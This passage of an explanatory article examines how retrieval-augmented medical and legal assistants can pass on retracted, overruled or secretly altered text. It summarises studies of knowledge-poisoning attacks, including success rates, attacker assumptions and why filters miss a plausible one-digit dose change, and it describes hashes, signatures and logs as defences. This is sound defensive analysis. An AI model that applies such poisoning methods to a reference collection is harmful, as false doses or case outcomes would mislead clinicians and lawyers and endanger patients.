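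The missing information was available elsewhere. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, had marked 392 of 397 retracted papers in another of Gracia's samples. A developer could look up each cited paper in a current list just before showing an answer, which would work even if the model had learned the paper's claims in training. This check takes little work, but it would miss claims that reached the assistant through a guideline and any retractions missing from the list.

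### How citators mark overruled decisions

Lawyers check whether a decision is still good law with a citator, a service that shows how later decisions treated it. The main American citators are Shepard's on Lexis, KeyCite on Westlaw and BCite on Bloomberg Law. Editors and software go through new decisions and record how each one treats the earlier cases it cites. A new decision might follow an earlier case, criticise it, distinguish it (find that its facts were too different for it to apply) or overrule it.

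The citator then reduces this history to a symbol. On Westlaw, a red flag means that a decision is no longer good law on at least one point, and a yellow flag marks less serious negative treatment. The rest of a red-flagged decision may still be valid, so a lawyer has to read the later case to avoid discarding a useful precedent.

Choosing a flag often takes judgement. When the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, it named the decisions it was overruling. Other courts reach a result that is incompatible with an earlier decision but don't mention that decision. An editor must then decide whether the conflict is serious enough to flag, and a citator that checks only cited cases may not detect it.

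Overruling also affects later work differently from retraction. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that told judges to accept federal agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear laws. But the court expressly preserved earlier rulings that had upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron*. A program that flagged every decision relying on *Chevron* would therefore flag many that lower courts must still follow. KeyCite has a separate warning for decisions that may be at risk because they rely on an overruled case, and leaves the lawyer to judge whether they are still valid.

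Citators make many mistakes. In *Evaluating Shepard's, KeyCite, and BCite for Case Validation Accuracy* (2018), the law librarian Paul Hellyer examined 357 pairs of cases in which at least one of the three services recorded negative treatment. Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two-thirds. The sample excluded negative treatment that all three missed, so the true error rates may have been higher. The publishers may have improved their services since then, and not every error in the study would have misled a lawyer about whether a case was still valid.

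Someone with editing rights could exploit this disagreement, as they could with drug-interaction ratings. Changing one entry from "overruled" to "distinguished" might remove a red flag, and the new label would look ordinary. A lawyer could settle the question by reading the later decision, but would be less likely to read it if the citator didn't mark it as important.

### Whether the warning reaches the user

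Westlaw and Lexis can show citator symbols beside the cases that their assistants cite. These symbols protect a lawyer who looks at the links, but they do not control what the model writes. The assistant may summarise an overruled rule as current law and place a correct red flag next to it. The flag is also lost when the lawyer copies the text into a memo.

Articles and practice guides are another weak point. A symbol marking the abortion cases as overruled would not have appeared on the three articles that Ask Practical Law AI misread. Assistants from other companies may lack these symbols, since competing publishers own Shepard's and KeyCite.

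Some warnings never enter the citator's data. In 2025, a New Jersey judge withdrew an error-filled opinion and had it removed from the docket, but no later decision overruled it.

The best measurement of what happens to official corrections comes from EU law, although it covers misprints rather than overruled decisions. The EU publishes a corrigendum when the text of a law contains an error. Gracia searched a public dataset of EU laws that developers use to train models for 2,082 passages with a known correction. The dataset still had the wrong version of 1,989 (95.5%). In a random sample of 100, 46 of the errors affected the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the law's scope. For instance, the French text of a directive on drivers' working time required employers to keep records for at least one year, which the EU had corrected to two.

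A lawyer who checked that passage against the original publication would find the same wrong number there. Both versions are genuine, and "one year" is as plausible as "two years".

Gracia also showed five language models the old and corrected versions of 59 passages and asked which applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Adding the name of the law did not help. When Gracia labelled each version with its date and identified the corrigendum, the four larger models chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time, and the smallest did so 65% of the time.

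The labels made the test easy, and the models did not have to find the passages themselves. An AI model also did most of the study's reading and classification, and Gracia co-founded a company that sells related tools. But the contrast is large enough to suggest a practical fix, which is to store the current status with every passage in an index so that the model receives the warning even when the retriever selects a single paragraph.

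## How a false passage reaches the answer

A label can warn a model that a journal has retracted a paper or that the EU has corrected a law. A secretly altered passage has no such label, so the retriever treats it like any other.

### Ranking by similarity

The embeddings in an index are vectors, or ordered lists of numbers, and the software makes one for each question as well. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. A common way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity:

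cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the question's vector and p is the passage's. To get q · p, the software multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. It then divides the sum by the product of the two vectors' lengths (a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The software gives the model the k passages with the highest scores.

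Real vectors usually have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a doctor asks for the maximum daily dose of drug A in severe kidney disease, and the question's vector is (2, 2, 1). The correct passage gives the dose as 10 mg and has the vector (2, 1, 2). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Both vectors have a length of 3, so the score is 8 divided by 3 × 3, or 0.889.

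Now suppose someone adds a copy of the passage that says 20 mg. Only one figure is different, so the vector barely moves, perhaps to (2, 1, 1.9). The false copy scores 0.897. With k = 5, the ranking might look like this:

| Rank | Passage | Score | Sent to the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drug A in severe kidney disease: at most 20 mg a day (false) | 0.897 | Yes |
| 2 | Drug A in severe kidney disease: at most 10 mg a day (correct) | 0.889 | Yes |
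| 3 | How the kidneys clear drug A | 0.812 | Yes |
| 4 | Dose of drug A in liver disease | 0.774 | Yes |
| 5 | Usual adult dose of drug A | 0.741 | Yes |
| 6 | Dose of drug B in severe kidney disease | 0.703 | No |
| 7 | Side effects of drug A | 0.664 | No |

The false passage ranked first by chance. With a different wrong figure, it might have ranked second, but it would still have reached the model because the formula measures a passage's relevance, not its truth. Many systems also search by keyword, but that would not help here because both passages contain the same words.

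In this example the model at least receives both doses and might detect the conflict. If someone had changed the original entry instead of adding a copy, the 10 mg passage would be gone, the passage about drug B would move up to fifth place, and nothing sent to the model would contradict the 20 mg dose.

A false passage can reach the model even when the knowledge base holds millions of others. A million new passages about other subjects would all score below the seven in the table, so the same five would still go to the model. Only passages that match the question better can displace the false one. There may be dozens of those for a common question, such as whether to give aspirin after a heart attack, but a drug reference may have only one passage on the dose of a rarely used drug in kidney disease, partly because its editors try to avoid repetition.

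### Collections of different sizes

An experiment by Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) supports this reasoning. In *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, they planted documents in three medical collections. They combined the collections with three retrievers, five sets of questions and five kinds of planted content, for a total of 225 setups. They assumed an attacker could add documents, run searches and see the results, and knew the questions people would ask.

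The team counted a success when the planted document came first or second for its question. The success rate ranged from 58% to 100% across the setups. Averaging the published rates for each collection shows how little its size mattered:

| Collection | Documents | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical textbooks | about 126,000 | 87% |
| StatPearls, a clinical reference | about 301,000 | 83% |
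| A sample of PubMed abstracts | about 2 million | 83% |

The attacker did not need the exact wording of the questions. When GPT-4 rephrased them, the planted documents still ranked first or second about 80% of the time in most setups. The team also had GPT-4 write 100 questions that doctors might commonly ask, and with one of the retrievers, the planted documents ranked first or second about 92% of the time.

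This is partly because the genuine passages were not very close to the questions. With the same retriever, the angle between a question and its five best genuine passages averaged about 70 degrees, a cosine similarity of only 0.34. A document written for one question can easily be closer to that question.

These figures cover only retrieval. Much of the planted content, such as invented personal details, was unrelated to the medical question, and the team did not measure how often a model repeated it in its answers.

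Xian and colleagues also built a defence, which compares the vector of each new document with those of documents known to be clean. It caught nearly all the planted documents in almost every setup. However, they set the threshold so that it would also flag about 5% of the clean reference documents. If it flagged other genuine documents at the same rate, a collection of two million would produce about 100,000 false alarms. The defence also relies on planted documents having unusual vectors. The altered dose in the example above has almost the same vector as the correct one, so the defence would probably miss it.

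### When the model reads a false passage

A false passage that reaches the top k may not change the answer. The model may give more weight to another passage or to what it learned in training.

Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, skipped retrieval and gave models the documents directly. The questions came from public tests of how search engines handle health misinformation, where experts had already labelled documents as helpful or harmful. The team also used credible-looking but misleading documents that a language model had written for an earlier project. These documents made the models' answers substantially less accurate, but the models could stay accurate if they also received helpful documents.

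That result is reassuring about added passages but not about altered ones, because an alteration removes the correct passage that would have helped. The models also resisted false claims about COVID-19 better than other false health claims. Their developers had probably trained them to resist well-known pandemic misinformation, but probably no one has trained a model to resist a wrong dose of an obscure drug.

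Some systems retrieve medical images along with their written reports. Given a chest X-ray, for example, they find similar X-rays and use the reports on them to help answer a question. In *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested such a system with a "semi-open" collection, to which an attacker could contribute through routine updates but had no direct access. They measured answers with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a system gives wrong answers or misses right ones. At a contamination level of 35%, a mixture of false text and images lowered the score of LLaVA-Med-1.5, a small medical model, from 58.00 to 47.08 on one set of X-rays. False text alone lowered it to 53.73, while false images alone did not lower it. The system already used a second model to check the relevance of retrieved items, but this did not prevent the drop.

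An attacker could not expect to contaminate anywhere near 35% of an edited reference unnoticed. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added only 40 false entries, less than 1% of each collection. They also assumed a less knowledgeable attacker, who could add entries and had seen a sample of the collection but did not know what users would ask. They tested five models on chest X-rays and microscope images of tissue, and performance fell by 8.78% on average.

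The average hides a large difference between questions that retrieved a false entry and questions that did not. These are GPT-5's results on two sets of chest X-rays, IU-Xray and MIMIC-CXR, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect:

| Task | No retrieval | Clean collection | Collection with false entries | Only questions that retrieved a false entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no, IU-Xray | 88.3 | 93.9 | 92.0 to 93.5 | 87.4 |
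| Yes-or-no, MIMIC-CXR | 61.3 | 73.2 | 63.5 to 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Multiple choice, IU-Xray | 84.4 | 94.2 | 84.3 to 91.7 | 76.3 |
| Multiple choice, MIMIC-CXR | 74.7 | 81.2 | 70.3 to 72.3 | 44.4 |

(The ranges are for two different retrievers.)

In all four rows, GPT-5 did worse with a false entry than with no retrieved material at all. Some of that gap may exist because the questions for which the system retrieved a false entry were harder than average. The system also retrieved only one entry per question, so the model had nothing to compare it with. That makes the test harsher than one with five retrieved entries (k = 5), but it closely resembles using a drug reference with a single relevant passage.

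Yang and colleagues used false entries that doctors could reasonably disagree about, because they argue that models often correct obvious medical errors from their own knowledge. In most comparisons, these entries did more damage than those from an earlier method. This suggests that a plausible change is more likely to get through than an absurd one, which weakens the case for relying on the model as the last check.

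The team tried three filters that removed unusual entries before retrieval, including one that discarded images that did not seem to match their reports, but the false entries still reached the top results about as often. Stronger filters applied during retrieval did not stop them either.

Users of a real system would also have trouble recognising passages like these. *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (2026) describes a set of false medical passages and chains of reasoning that a language model wrote for exam questions. Independent medical reviewers judged 93.9% of the items in the final set to be plausible and to support the wrong answer.

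### What filters remove along with the false passages

In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (November 2026), Sung, Zhou and colleagues examined what a curator would lose by filtering more strictly. They used 623 questions and two public collections of scientific and medical text, with 5,183 and 3,633 documents. They assumed that an attacker could publish documents that the system would index, but could not change anything already in it. For each question they added one to five false documents, and five made up only 0.10% to 0.14% of the collection.

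With a retriever that combined keywords and meaning, a single false document reached the top ten for every question in the first collection, SciFact, and for 89% of those in the second, NFCorpus. Adding more false documents mainly pushed genuine evidence down the list. The share of SciFact questions with at least one relevant document in the top ten fell from 66% before the attack to 55% with five false documents.

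Attackers succeeded more often when they knew more of the important words in the question. For longer SciFact questions, an attacker who knew two of these words got a false document into the top ten 39.5% of the time, compared with 89.5% for an attacker who knew four.

Sung and colleagues then tried a filter that rejects documents whose wording is too close to the question. At a strict setting, it cut the success rate of the four-word attack to 5.3% on SciFact and 0.3% on NFCorpus. But it also rejected many good documents, since a document that answers a question naturally shares words with it. Ranking quality without any attack, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.465 to 0.082 on SciFact and from 0.267 to 0.065 on NFCorpus, which would leave a curator with a barely usable search function.

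A looser setting kept most of the quality on SciFact, but 78% of the four-word attacks got through. The team also tried reordering the results to make them more varied, but just as many questions had a false document in the top ten.

The false documents in this study were easy to recognise, and the team did not test whether any model treated them as true. Other retrievers may do better or worse. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) reports tests of newer retrievers that added 10 or 50 false documents to collections of millions, with results that varied substantially between retrievers and collections. Many of these documents were also partly gibberish in a mixture of languages, so an editor would have rejected them immediately.

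All the filters flag documents that are unusual or suspiciously close to the question. A genuine dosing table with one wrong number is neither, so a filter strict enough to reject it would also reject the original.

### Tests on case law

Researchers have studied legal collections much less. Xian and colleagues ran a smaller version of their experiment with a public set of questions and answers on Australian law. The planted documents ranked first or second 78% to 92% of the time, about as often as in the medical tests. The team again measured retrieval, not the answers a lawyer would read.

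*CanLegalRAGBench* (2026) tests how well systems answer questions from 588 genuine Canadian legal documents. *J&H* (2025) tests how language models handle false legal knowledge, but it does not test a case-law database. There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers altered real decisions in a searchable collection and measured the effect on an assistant's answers.

The effect of altering a decision would probably depend on how often other courts had quoted it. Hundreds of later opinions may repeat the rule from a famous case, so a question about the rule would retrieve many correct statements of it. If someone changed the original, the model would receive conflicting passages and might well give the majority version. But an unpublished trial court ruling from last month has no later opinions that repeat it. Lawyers often need such rulings to find out how a particular judge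 has handled a type of motion, and one changed word in the outcome would give them the wrong answer.

### The disease that did not exist

The best-known real-world test involved no access to anyone's systems. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her colleagues invented an eye condition called bixonimania, with sore eyes and discoloured eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed).

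The team made the hoax obvious to anyone who read the papers. The lead author's name roughly means "lying loser", and the university does not exist. The acknowledgements include thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper includes the sentence "This entire paper is made up".

Chatbots presented bixonimania, an invented disease, as real. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that too much blue light caused it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions that only described discoloured eyelids and blue light.

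In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström gave a more measured account of the symptom questions. The chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and offered bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen.

She had set up the experiment to show students how web pages end up in a model's training data. Companies rarely retrain a model within weeks, so at least some of the chatbots probably found the pages through live web search instead. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), appeared only on 6 May, so it cannot have caused the April answers. The blog posts may have been enough to produce them.

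The invented condition then appeared in a peer-reviewed medical journal. In November 2024, *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* by Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), a study of 250 patients in India with dark circles under their eyes, which are a real complaint. Its discussion section describes bixonimania as "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" (POM, or periorbital melanosis, is the medical term for dark circles) and cites a source for it. The authors, reviewers and editors did not remove the claim before publication.

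The paper also entered PubMed Central, the National Library of Medicine's archive of full-text articles. *Cureus* retracted it on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publication. On 10 April, shortly after *Nature* reported the hoax, the preprint server withdrew the second preprint, citing fabricated content. Several chatbots then began to identify bixonimania as fake.

Osmanovic Thunström believes that the journal article made the chatbots more confident that the disease was real. That is plausible, but the published accounts don't compare the chatbots' answers before and after the article appeared.

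The experiment provides limited evidence about curated collections. The chatbots were general ones drawing on the open web, and nobody tested a clinical assistant such as OpenEvidence or UpToDate Expert AI. Inventing a disease also made the hoax unusually easy. No medical textbook explains that bixonimania does not exist, so a search for the name in 2024 would have found only the hoax. A false claim about a real disease would have had to compete with genuine sources.

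The *Cureus* case is more relevant. A false claim moved from a preprint server into a peer-reviewed journal and then into a public archive, although the hoax team submitted nothing to the journal or the archive. A knowledge base that copied the journal in full would have included the sentence about bixonimania, with a genuine citation and a valid provenance record. At a service like UpToDate, doctors decide what to write about each condition, and they would probably have ignored a passing remark in a study of dark circles.

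The hoaxers wanted to be discovered and put jokes on almost every page, but the false claim still stayed in the journal for more than a year. Someone who wanted to deceive the reviewers would have left the jokes out.

### How far the experiments apply to real products

An editor at a medical publisher could fairly object that the experiments skip the hardest step, because the researchers placed the false documents in the collection themselves. Xian and colleagues defend the assumption that an attacker could do the same by saying that PubMed is open to the public, but the public can only read it. An attacker would normally have to publish in a journal that PubMed covers. UpToDate is even harder to get into, because its own editors control every entry.

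This objection is strong for outsiders. It is weaker for people who already have permission to write, like those behind Practice Fusion's opioid alert, and for intruders who get into the index itself. It also does not apply to the less protected sources that some assistants search alongside the edited ones. For example, anyone who can save a file to a law firm's shared drive may be able to add a passage.

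Attackers can predict many of the questions that users will ask in medicine and law, although Yang and colleagues criticise most earlier studies for assuming that attackers know them. For example, anyone could guess that doctors will ask a drug reference about doses in kidney disease. An attacker who alters an existing entry does not need to guess, because the entry already ranks well for the questions it answers.

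The other objection is that these researchers all tested laboratory systems. Companies may combine several retrievers, give more weight to recent or authoritative sources, and have a second model check each answer against its citations. They publish few details, so outsiders cannot tell how much these measures help. Some would do little about an altered entry, because a preference for authoritative sources would favour it and an answer based on it would pass a citation check. The models have also improved since 2025, and a newer one may know more about the correct dose. But a company that tells its assistant to rely only on the retrieved text loses some of that protection, because the model is supposed to set its own knowledge aside.

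Outsiders cannot safely test how often false passages reach the answers of a live product, because a false dose in a clinical assistant could hurt a patient. The publishers could run this test safely on a private copy. They could make small, plausible changes to a few hundred doses or case outcomes, ask the same questions before and after, and count how many of the errors reached the answers.

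## How to prove that a document has not been altered

An editor can detect that a drug dose has been changed, without knowing the correct dose, by comparing the file with a record of what the publisher released. Software companies have long used hashes, digital signatures and append-only logs to protect their updates in this way. These methods are harder to apply to AI assistants because they usually protect whole files, but the model reads short passages.

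### How a hash reveals a changed digit

A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file. Real hash functions are complicated, but a toy version shows the principle. Computers store every character as a number, such as 49 for "1" and 50 for "2". The toy program starts with a total of zero. For each character, it multiplies the total by 31, adds the character's number and keeps the last four digits.

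Suppose a medical society releases a guideline that limits drug A to 10 mg a day, and someone changes the limit to 20 mg in a copy. Hashing just the dose is enough to show the effect:

| Character | Running total for "10 mg" | Running total for "20 mg" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0049 | 0050 |
| 0 | 1567 | 1598 |
| space | 8609 | 9570 |
| m | 6988 | 6779 |
| g | 6731 | 0252 |

When the society released the guideline, it also posted 6731, a number that a program had computed from the text. A hospital that runs the same program on its copy gets 0252, so its copy differs from what the society released. The hospital can't tell from the numbers which character changed, or whether somebody was only correcting a misprint.

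Because there are only 10,000 possible values, a forger could add different characters to the end of the false version until it also gave 6731. SHA-256, a standard hash function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given hash. *VCT* (2026), a design for tamper-evident chatbot transcripts, relies on the assumption that no one can do this, as do most such systems.

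The hospital also has to get the hash from somewhere the forger can't reach. An intruder who controls the society's website could replace the guideline and then post 0252 beside it.

### Signatures and logs

A digital signature deals with that intruder:

1. The society creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key, usually in a certificate from an organisation that readers already trust.
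2. At release, the society's software hashes the guideline and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature.
3. The hospital's software hashes its own copy and uses the public key to check that the signature fits.

Without the private key, the intruder can't make a signature that fits the 20 mg version.

A medical society's guideline from last year still has a valid signature, so an intruder could put it back on the website and restore a dose that the society has since lowered. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) tested attacks of this kind on a small offline assistant that receives its documents in signed bundles. Signature and hash checks alone let through six of nine attacks. To stop those six, the software also had to check version numbers, expiry dates, compatibility and whether the publisher had cancelled the signing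 key.

An append-only log records what the publisher released and in what order. Each entry contains a file's hash, the date and the hash of the entry before it. If someone rewrites entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41, so the forger has to rewrite every later entry too. Anyone who saved the latest hash before the rewrite can then see that the history has changed. If nobody outside the organisation saved it, an insider could rebuild the whole log unnoticed.

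Large logs combine the hashes in pairs, then do the same with the results until one hash covers the whole log. In a log of a million entries, a reader needs about 20 hashes to confirm that it contains a particular file.

| Fault | Hash on the publisher's site | Digital signature | Log that outsiders watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder changes a copy | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| An intruder changes the file and the posted hash | Missed | Detected | Detected |
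| Someone passes off an old version as current | Detected if the site lists only the current hash | Missed | Detected |
| The publisher quietly replaces its own file | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| A thief signs a false file with a stolen key | Detected if the thief can't change the site | Missed | Detected if the publisher looks for entries it didn't make |
| Someone changes the draft before release | Missed | Missed | Missed |
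| The rightful author signs a false statement | Missed | Missed | Missed |

After a publisher revokes a stolen signing key, someone still has to work out which of the earlier signatures are genuine. A dated log of signatures makes this much easier.

A false statement from a rightful author is the hardest case. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested this by giving their assistant a correctly signed bundle with false passages about 30 questions that it had previously answered correctly. The bundle passed every check. The assistant then got each of the 30 questions wrong or declined to answer it, and gave the planted answer to 14. Thirteen of those 14 answers also passed later checks on whether the retrieved text was relevant and supported the answer, because the false text did support them.

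### How the proof gets lost

Suppose the society's guideline is an 80-page signed PDF. An assistant's software extracts the text, removes the page headers, splits the rest into passages and may add a summary. A missing line break is enough to change the hash, so even accurately copied passages don't match the signed file. If someone changes 10 mg to 20 mg in the index, the PDF and its signature remain intact. A doctor who follows the citation and reads the right page could notice the difference, but the software has nothing to check the passage against.

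The US Government Publishing Office (GPO) signs federal documents and tells users that text copied from a signed PDF is no longer signed. It also suggests that users who want to annotate a signed file print it to a new PDF, which still shows GPO's eagle seal but has no signature. Many web browsers also open PDFs without checking signatures, so a reader could easily mistake the image of the seal for proof that the document has not been altered.

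The index has another weak point because the retriever ranks vectors, not text. In *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) studied signed bundles that include precomputed vectors so that small devices don't have to compute them. An insider at the publisher could ship genuine text with vectors that cause it to be retrieved for the wrong questions, and the signature would still be valid.

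The device could recompute each vector, but different computers give very slightly different results. A checker may therefore accept any vector within a certain angle of its own. Suppose the correct passage is 40° from a question and the closest wrong passage is 42° away. If the checker tolerates 2.56°, an attacker can turn the wrong passage's vector to 39.44° and put it first. In general, the attack works when

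(angle to the closest wrong passage) − (angle to the correct passage) < tolerated angle

The correct passage often ranks ahead of the next one by only a few degrees. On a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, a tolerance of 2.56° left 25% of the questions vulnerable to attack with one embedding model and 17% with another. Software that rounds its numbers heavily needs a tolerance of about 25°, which left nearly all the questions vulnerable. In a test on a real device, an attack within the wider tolerance cut correct answers from 75% to 39%.

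Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found a fix for databases that store vectors as coarse codes. The checker computes its own codes from the text, allows a supplied code to differ only where a tiny rounding error could explain it, and then stores its own codes anyway. This method accepted every unaltered vector in their samples and blocked all 60 vectors altered in one attack. A curator who computes the vectors from checked text doesn't have to trust the publisher's, but still has to protect the index afterwards.

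### Keeping the proof with the passage

One remedy is to hash each passage. The curator checks the signature on the original document, extracts the text and splits it into passages, then hashes each passage and signs the list of hashes. Just before the model reads a passage, software hashes it again and leaves it out if the new hash differs from the one on the list.

Some research designs use hashes to detect altered entries. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a system that stores a keyed hash with each public entry. Only someone with the administrator's secret key can compute the right value, and if the values don't match, the system restores an earlier version. It runs this check when it sets up a user, so it might not catch a change made later. *MutMem* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, checks an item's signature, hash and version every time before releasing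 it, and withholds anything it can't verify.

A passage hash of a summary shows only that nobody has changed the summary since it was written. To check whether the summary was accurate, a reviewer needs a link to the signed original, preferably with the page and paragraph.

The curator should store a hash of the original document with the link, because the page behind a link can change. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the NSA, CISA, FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, describes how attackers can buy expired web domains that a dataset still links to. For some datasets of web images, buying enough domains to do damage costs as little as $60.

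Dated snapshots of the whole knowledge base are useful once someone suspects a problem. If a suspect 20 mg dose is in the June snapshot but not the May one, the publisher knows roughly when it appeared and which answers may have relied on it. However, a snapshot can preserve a bad edit that nobody noticed before it was taken.

Publishers can also require two people to approve a change. In Feretzakis and Papaspyridis's design, one key is enough to add a passage, but changing or deleting one requires signatures from several editors. Together with version checks and a log, this requirement stopped all 12 attacks on the update process that the researchers tried. However, a single key holder can still add a false passage, which can be enough to mislead an assistant.

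The second editor also has to notice what is wrong. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tried using a language model to flag updates that silently changed a fact. It scored 0.18, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because it treated a near-copy with one changed fact as agreeing with the original. Flagging near-copies of existing passages scored 0.998, although this method missed a full paraphrase. A near-copy check would probably flag the change from 10 mg to 20 mg, but the editor would still need to know which dose the evidence supports.

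### Signed documents on govinfo

The U.S. Government Publishing Office (GPO) publishes laws, regulations and other federal documents on its website, govinfo. Its 2020 policy requires checksums (hashes or similar values) for content in its online system and the digital signature of the Superintendent of Documents on PDFs. In Adobe's software, a reader can click the eagle seal to check the signature, and a yellow warning icon appears if someone has altered the file. GPO also checks its stored files for changes, according to its *Digital Preservation*.

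Govinfo has an incomplete collection of opinions from many lower federal courts. Courts joined voluntarily after a pilot in 2011, and Gallagher Law Library (2014) counted 87 participating courts in May 2014, not quite half the total. The collection had passed a million opinions by March 2014, according to the Federal Depository Library Program (FDLP). It still includes only selected opinions, starting in 2004, according to FDLP's *Judicial Information*.

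GPO's signature shows that a document "has not been altered since it was disseminated by GPO", but it doesn't cover earlier changes. If an intruder changed an opinion in a court's own system before the court sent it to GPO, GPO would still sign the false version. The signature also can't verify the copies on Westlaw and Lexis, because editors there correct spelling and add headnotes. A publisher could still compare its text with the signed PDF and have someone explain each difference.

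It is unclear how many medical publishers sign their guidelines. GPO's *Digital Content Solutions* offers to sign other agencies' PDFs, so federal agencies such as the CDC could use this service for their guidelines. It would be less useful for drug labels, because developers usually take those from DailyMed as structured files rather than PDFs.

### The state law on electronic legal material

Many US states have a law about proving that online legal texts are genuine. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act* (2011) is a model that each state can adopt and adapt. If a state publishes a legal text only online, or designates the online version as official, the act requires the state to:

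- give users a way to confirm that their copy matches what the state published
- preserve the text, including versions no longer in force
- keep it permanently available to the public

Under the Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act, courts presume that an authenticated copy is accurate, and anyone who disagrees has to prove otherwise. The act leaves the choice of technology to the states. When the Uniform Law Commission wrote it, Utah was using hashes for its administrative code and Delaware was using signatures.

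Twenty-five states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Legal Materials Act (UELMA). The American Association of Law Libraries' *UELMA Enactments* lists 22 of them, along with the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands. The other three adopted the act in 2025. Montana passed *HB 111* (2025), Oklahoma's version became law in May, according to Plural Policy's *HB 2258* (2025), and the Arkansas version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Justia's *Uniform Electronic Legal Materials Act* (2025).

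The act lets states choose whether to cover court opinions, because the commission was concerned that some state legislatures have no authority over how courts publish their decisions. On AALL's list, only Connecticut, Hawaii, Idaho, Illinois, Indiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands expressly include them. Michigan covers court materials through a separate agreement. A state can also protect its opinions without the act, as Arkansas was already doing in 2011 by signing them.

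The act has less effect than the number of enactments suggests, because a state that keeps its printed code as the official one has no duty to authenticate the online copy. By 2025, only Ohio, Minnesota, Iowa, Hawaii, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands had designated their online codes as official under the act. Cost may partly explain why so few had done so. California expected to pay at least $135,000 to set up its system and $40,000 to $70,000 a year to run it, although many states expected no extra cost.

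The act also doesn't cover how a state protects a text before publishing it. It applies only to a state's official publisher, which can't be a private company, so it places no duty on Westlaw, Lexis or an AI company that copies from them.

### Official guidance on AI data

The guidance from NSA, CISA and the FBI recommends most of these methods. It advises organisations to use hashes to check data in storage and in transit, to sign the original version, and to have each person who makes a change sign the revision. It also advises them to record changes in a signed, append-only ledger, so that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data". This would make it harder for one person, such as a pharmacist with administrator rights, to change an entry without leaving a trace.

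The guidance on securing AI data is voluntary, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages organisations to review it. The guidance covers data used to train and operate AI systems, but much of the detail is about training. For example, it advises developers to check a database's certificate at the start of a training run and stop if the check fails. A clinical or legal assistant would need a similar check whenever it rebuilds its index, and ideally whenever it retrieves a passage.

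NSA, CISA and the FBI acknowledge that a record of origin can't show whether content is true, and that subtle edits which look valid to human reviewers are harder to defend against. They also suggest monitoring a system's performance, because an abrupt, dramatic change is more likely than a slow decline to be an attack. But one wrong dose among thousands of correct ones would hardly affect average performance.

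## Whether audits catch subtle manipulation

Hashes and logs reveal a changed entry only if somebody checks them. When companies explain why customers should trust an assistant, they mostly describe other kinds of checks. Four are common, and each examines something different:

| Check | What it examines | It would catch a changed dose if | It would miss one if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit | Logins, permissions, approvals and backups | The change broke the company's rules and left a trace | An authorised person made the change |
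| Expert sampling | A selection of entries or answers | The entry was in the sample and the expert recognised the error | The entry was outside the sample, or the false dose looked normal |
| Benchmark test | The assistant's answers to a fixed set of questions | A question depended on that dose and the answer key had the right one | No question depended on it |
| Automatic comparison | Every entry or answer, set against another source | The other source had the right dose | The other source had the same error, or no dose at all |

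### Security audits

Many American software companies pay for a SOC 2 audit, in which an independent accountant examines how a company runs and protects its systems. The criteria come from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, whose *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) has one category for each item in its title. A type 1 report covers only the design of a company's controls, while a type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period of time and describes the auditor's tests.

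A SOC 2 audit is useful against intruders because the auditor examines how the company grants and removes access and how it prevents unauthorised changes. If the publisher of a drug reference let former employees keep their passwords, the auditor should notice.

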